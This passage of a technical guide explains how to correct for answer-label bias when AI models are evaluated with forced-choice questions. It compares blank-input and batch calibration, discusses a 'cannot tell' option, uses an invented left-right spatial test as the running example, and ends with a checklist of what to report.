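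Correction with blank inputs has had mixed results. Bhatt and Ivanova compared the methods on two small Llama 3.1 models. In eight comparisons with two-option questions, blank-input correction changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +11.8 points. In eight comparisons with four-option questions, it lowered accuracy every time, by up to 14 points.

The correction can also fail when the lean changes with the angle. Suppose the invented model leans toward "left" as strongly on blank inputs as it does at 90°. Subtracting that lean at every angle balances the answers at 90°. But the model already answers "right" too often at 180°, and the subtraction makes it do so even more. Accuracy at 180° falls from 80% to 66%, and overall accuracy falls from 74% to 68%.

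Zhou and colleagues replaced the blank with the average score over a batch of real items. In the left-right test, the tester could calculate this average separately for each angle. Because both answers are equally common at every angle, each average would provide a suitable cut-off without labels. But if one answer is correct more often than the other in a batch, the average reflects that imbalance as well as the model's preference, so subtracting it can shift the scores of correctly answered items toward the wrong answer.

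Balanced answers can also be inaccurate. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), batch correction restored balance in all 298 conditions in which models had collapsed onto one answer, but restored accuracy in only 207. For Wu and Latecki's eight models, correction without labels barely changed average accuracy, which was 72.4% before and 72.1% after.

Two refinements are useful here. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes measuring the blank separately for each option order, so that a preference for a position doesn't distort the correction. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) averaged the preferences on empty prompts and on a 10% sample of real items, then corrected more strongly when the model was less confident. This fits their finding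 that preferences were stronger on harder questions. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, for example, chose its answers evenly on easy four-option questions but picked "A" nearly three times as often as it should have on hard ones. For the invented model, the second refinement would do less damage at 0° and 45° but could still do harm at 135°, where the model is unsure and leans toward "right".

### Allowing "cannot tell"

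A "cannot tell" option changes what the score measures. Accuracy on the items the model answers can rise just because it skips the hard ones, so the tester must also report how many items the model answered. Counting each "cannot tell" as half a point keeps the result comparable with a forced choice, in which guessing earns half a point on average.

A model may use the "cannot tell" option too rarely or too often, and the option can also hide a default. At 90°, the invented model says "left" for 320 images and "right" for 80. If it instead answered "cannot tell" for 240 of those 320 images, it would say "left" and "right" 80 times each, but it would be no better at finding the cube. The tester should therefore count "cannot tell" answers separately for each correct answer at each angle.

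### What to report

- The model version, test dates, full prompts, temperature, top_p and reasoning settings.
- The number of scenes, images per scene and repeats.
- How often the model gave each answer at each angle, separately for "left" and "right" items, including invalid answers and "cannot tell".
- A1, A2, discrimination score and label pull at each angle, with intervals that resample scenes and the method used to correct for testing several angles.
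- Results for each option order, set of labels and version of the question.
- Results on the easy, blank and undecidable items.
- For any correction, the data used to set it and the results before and after.
- The individual answers, with the scene and image that each one belongs to.
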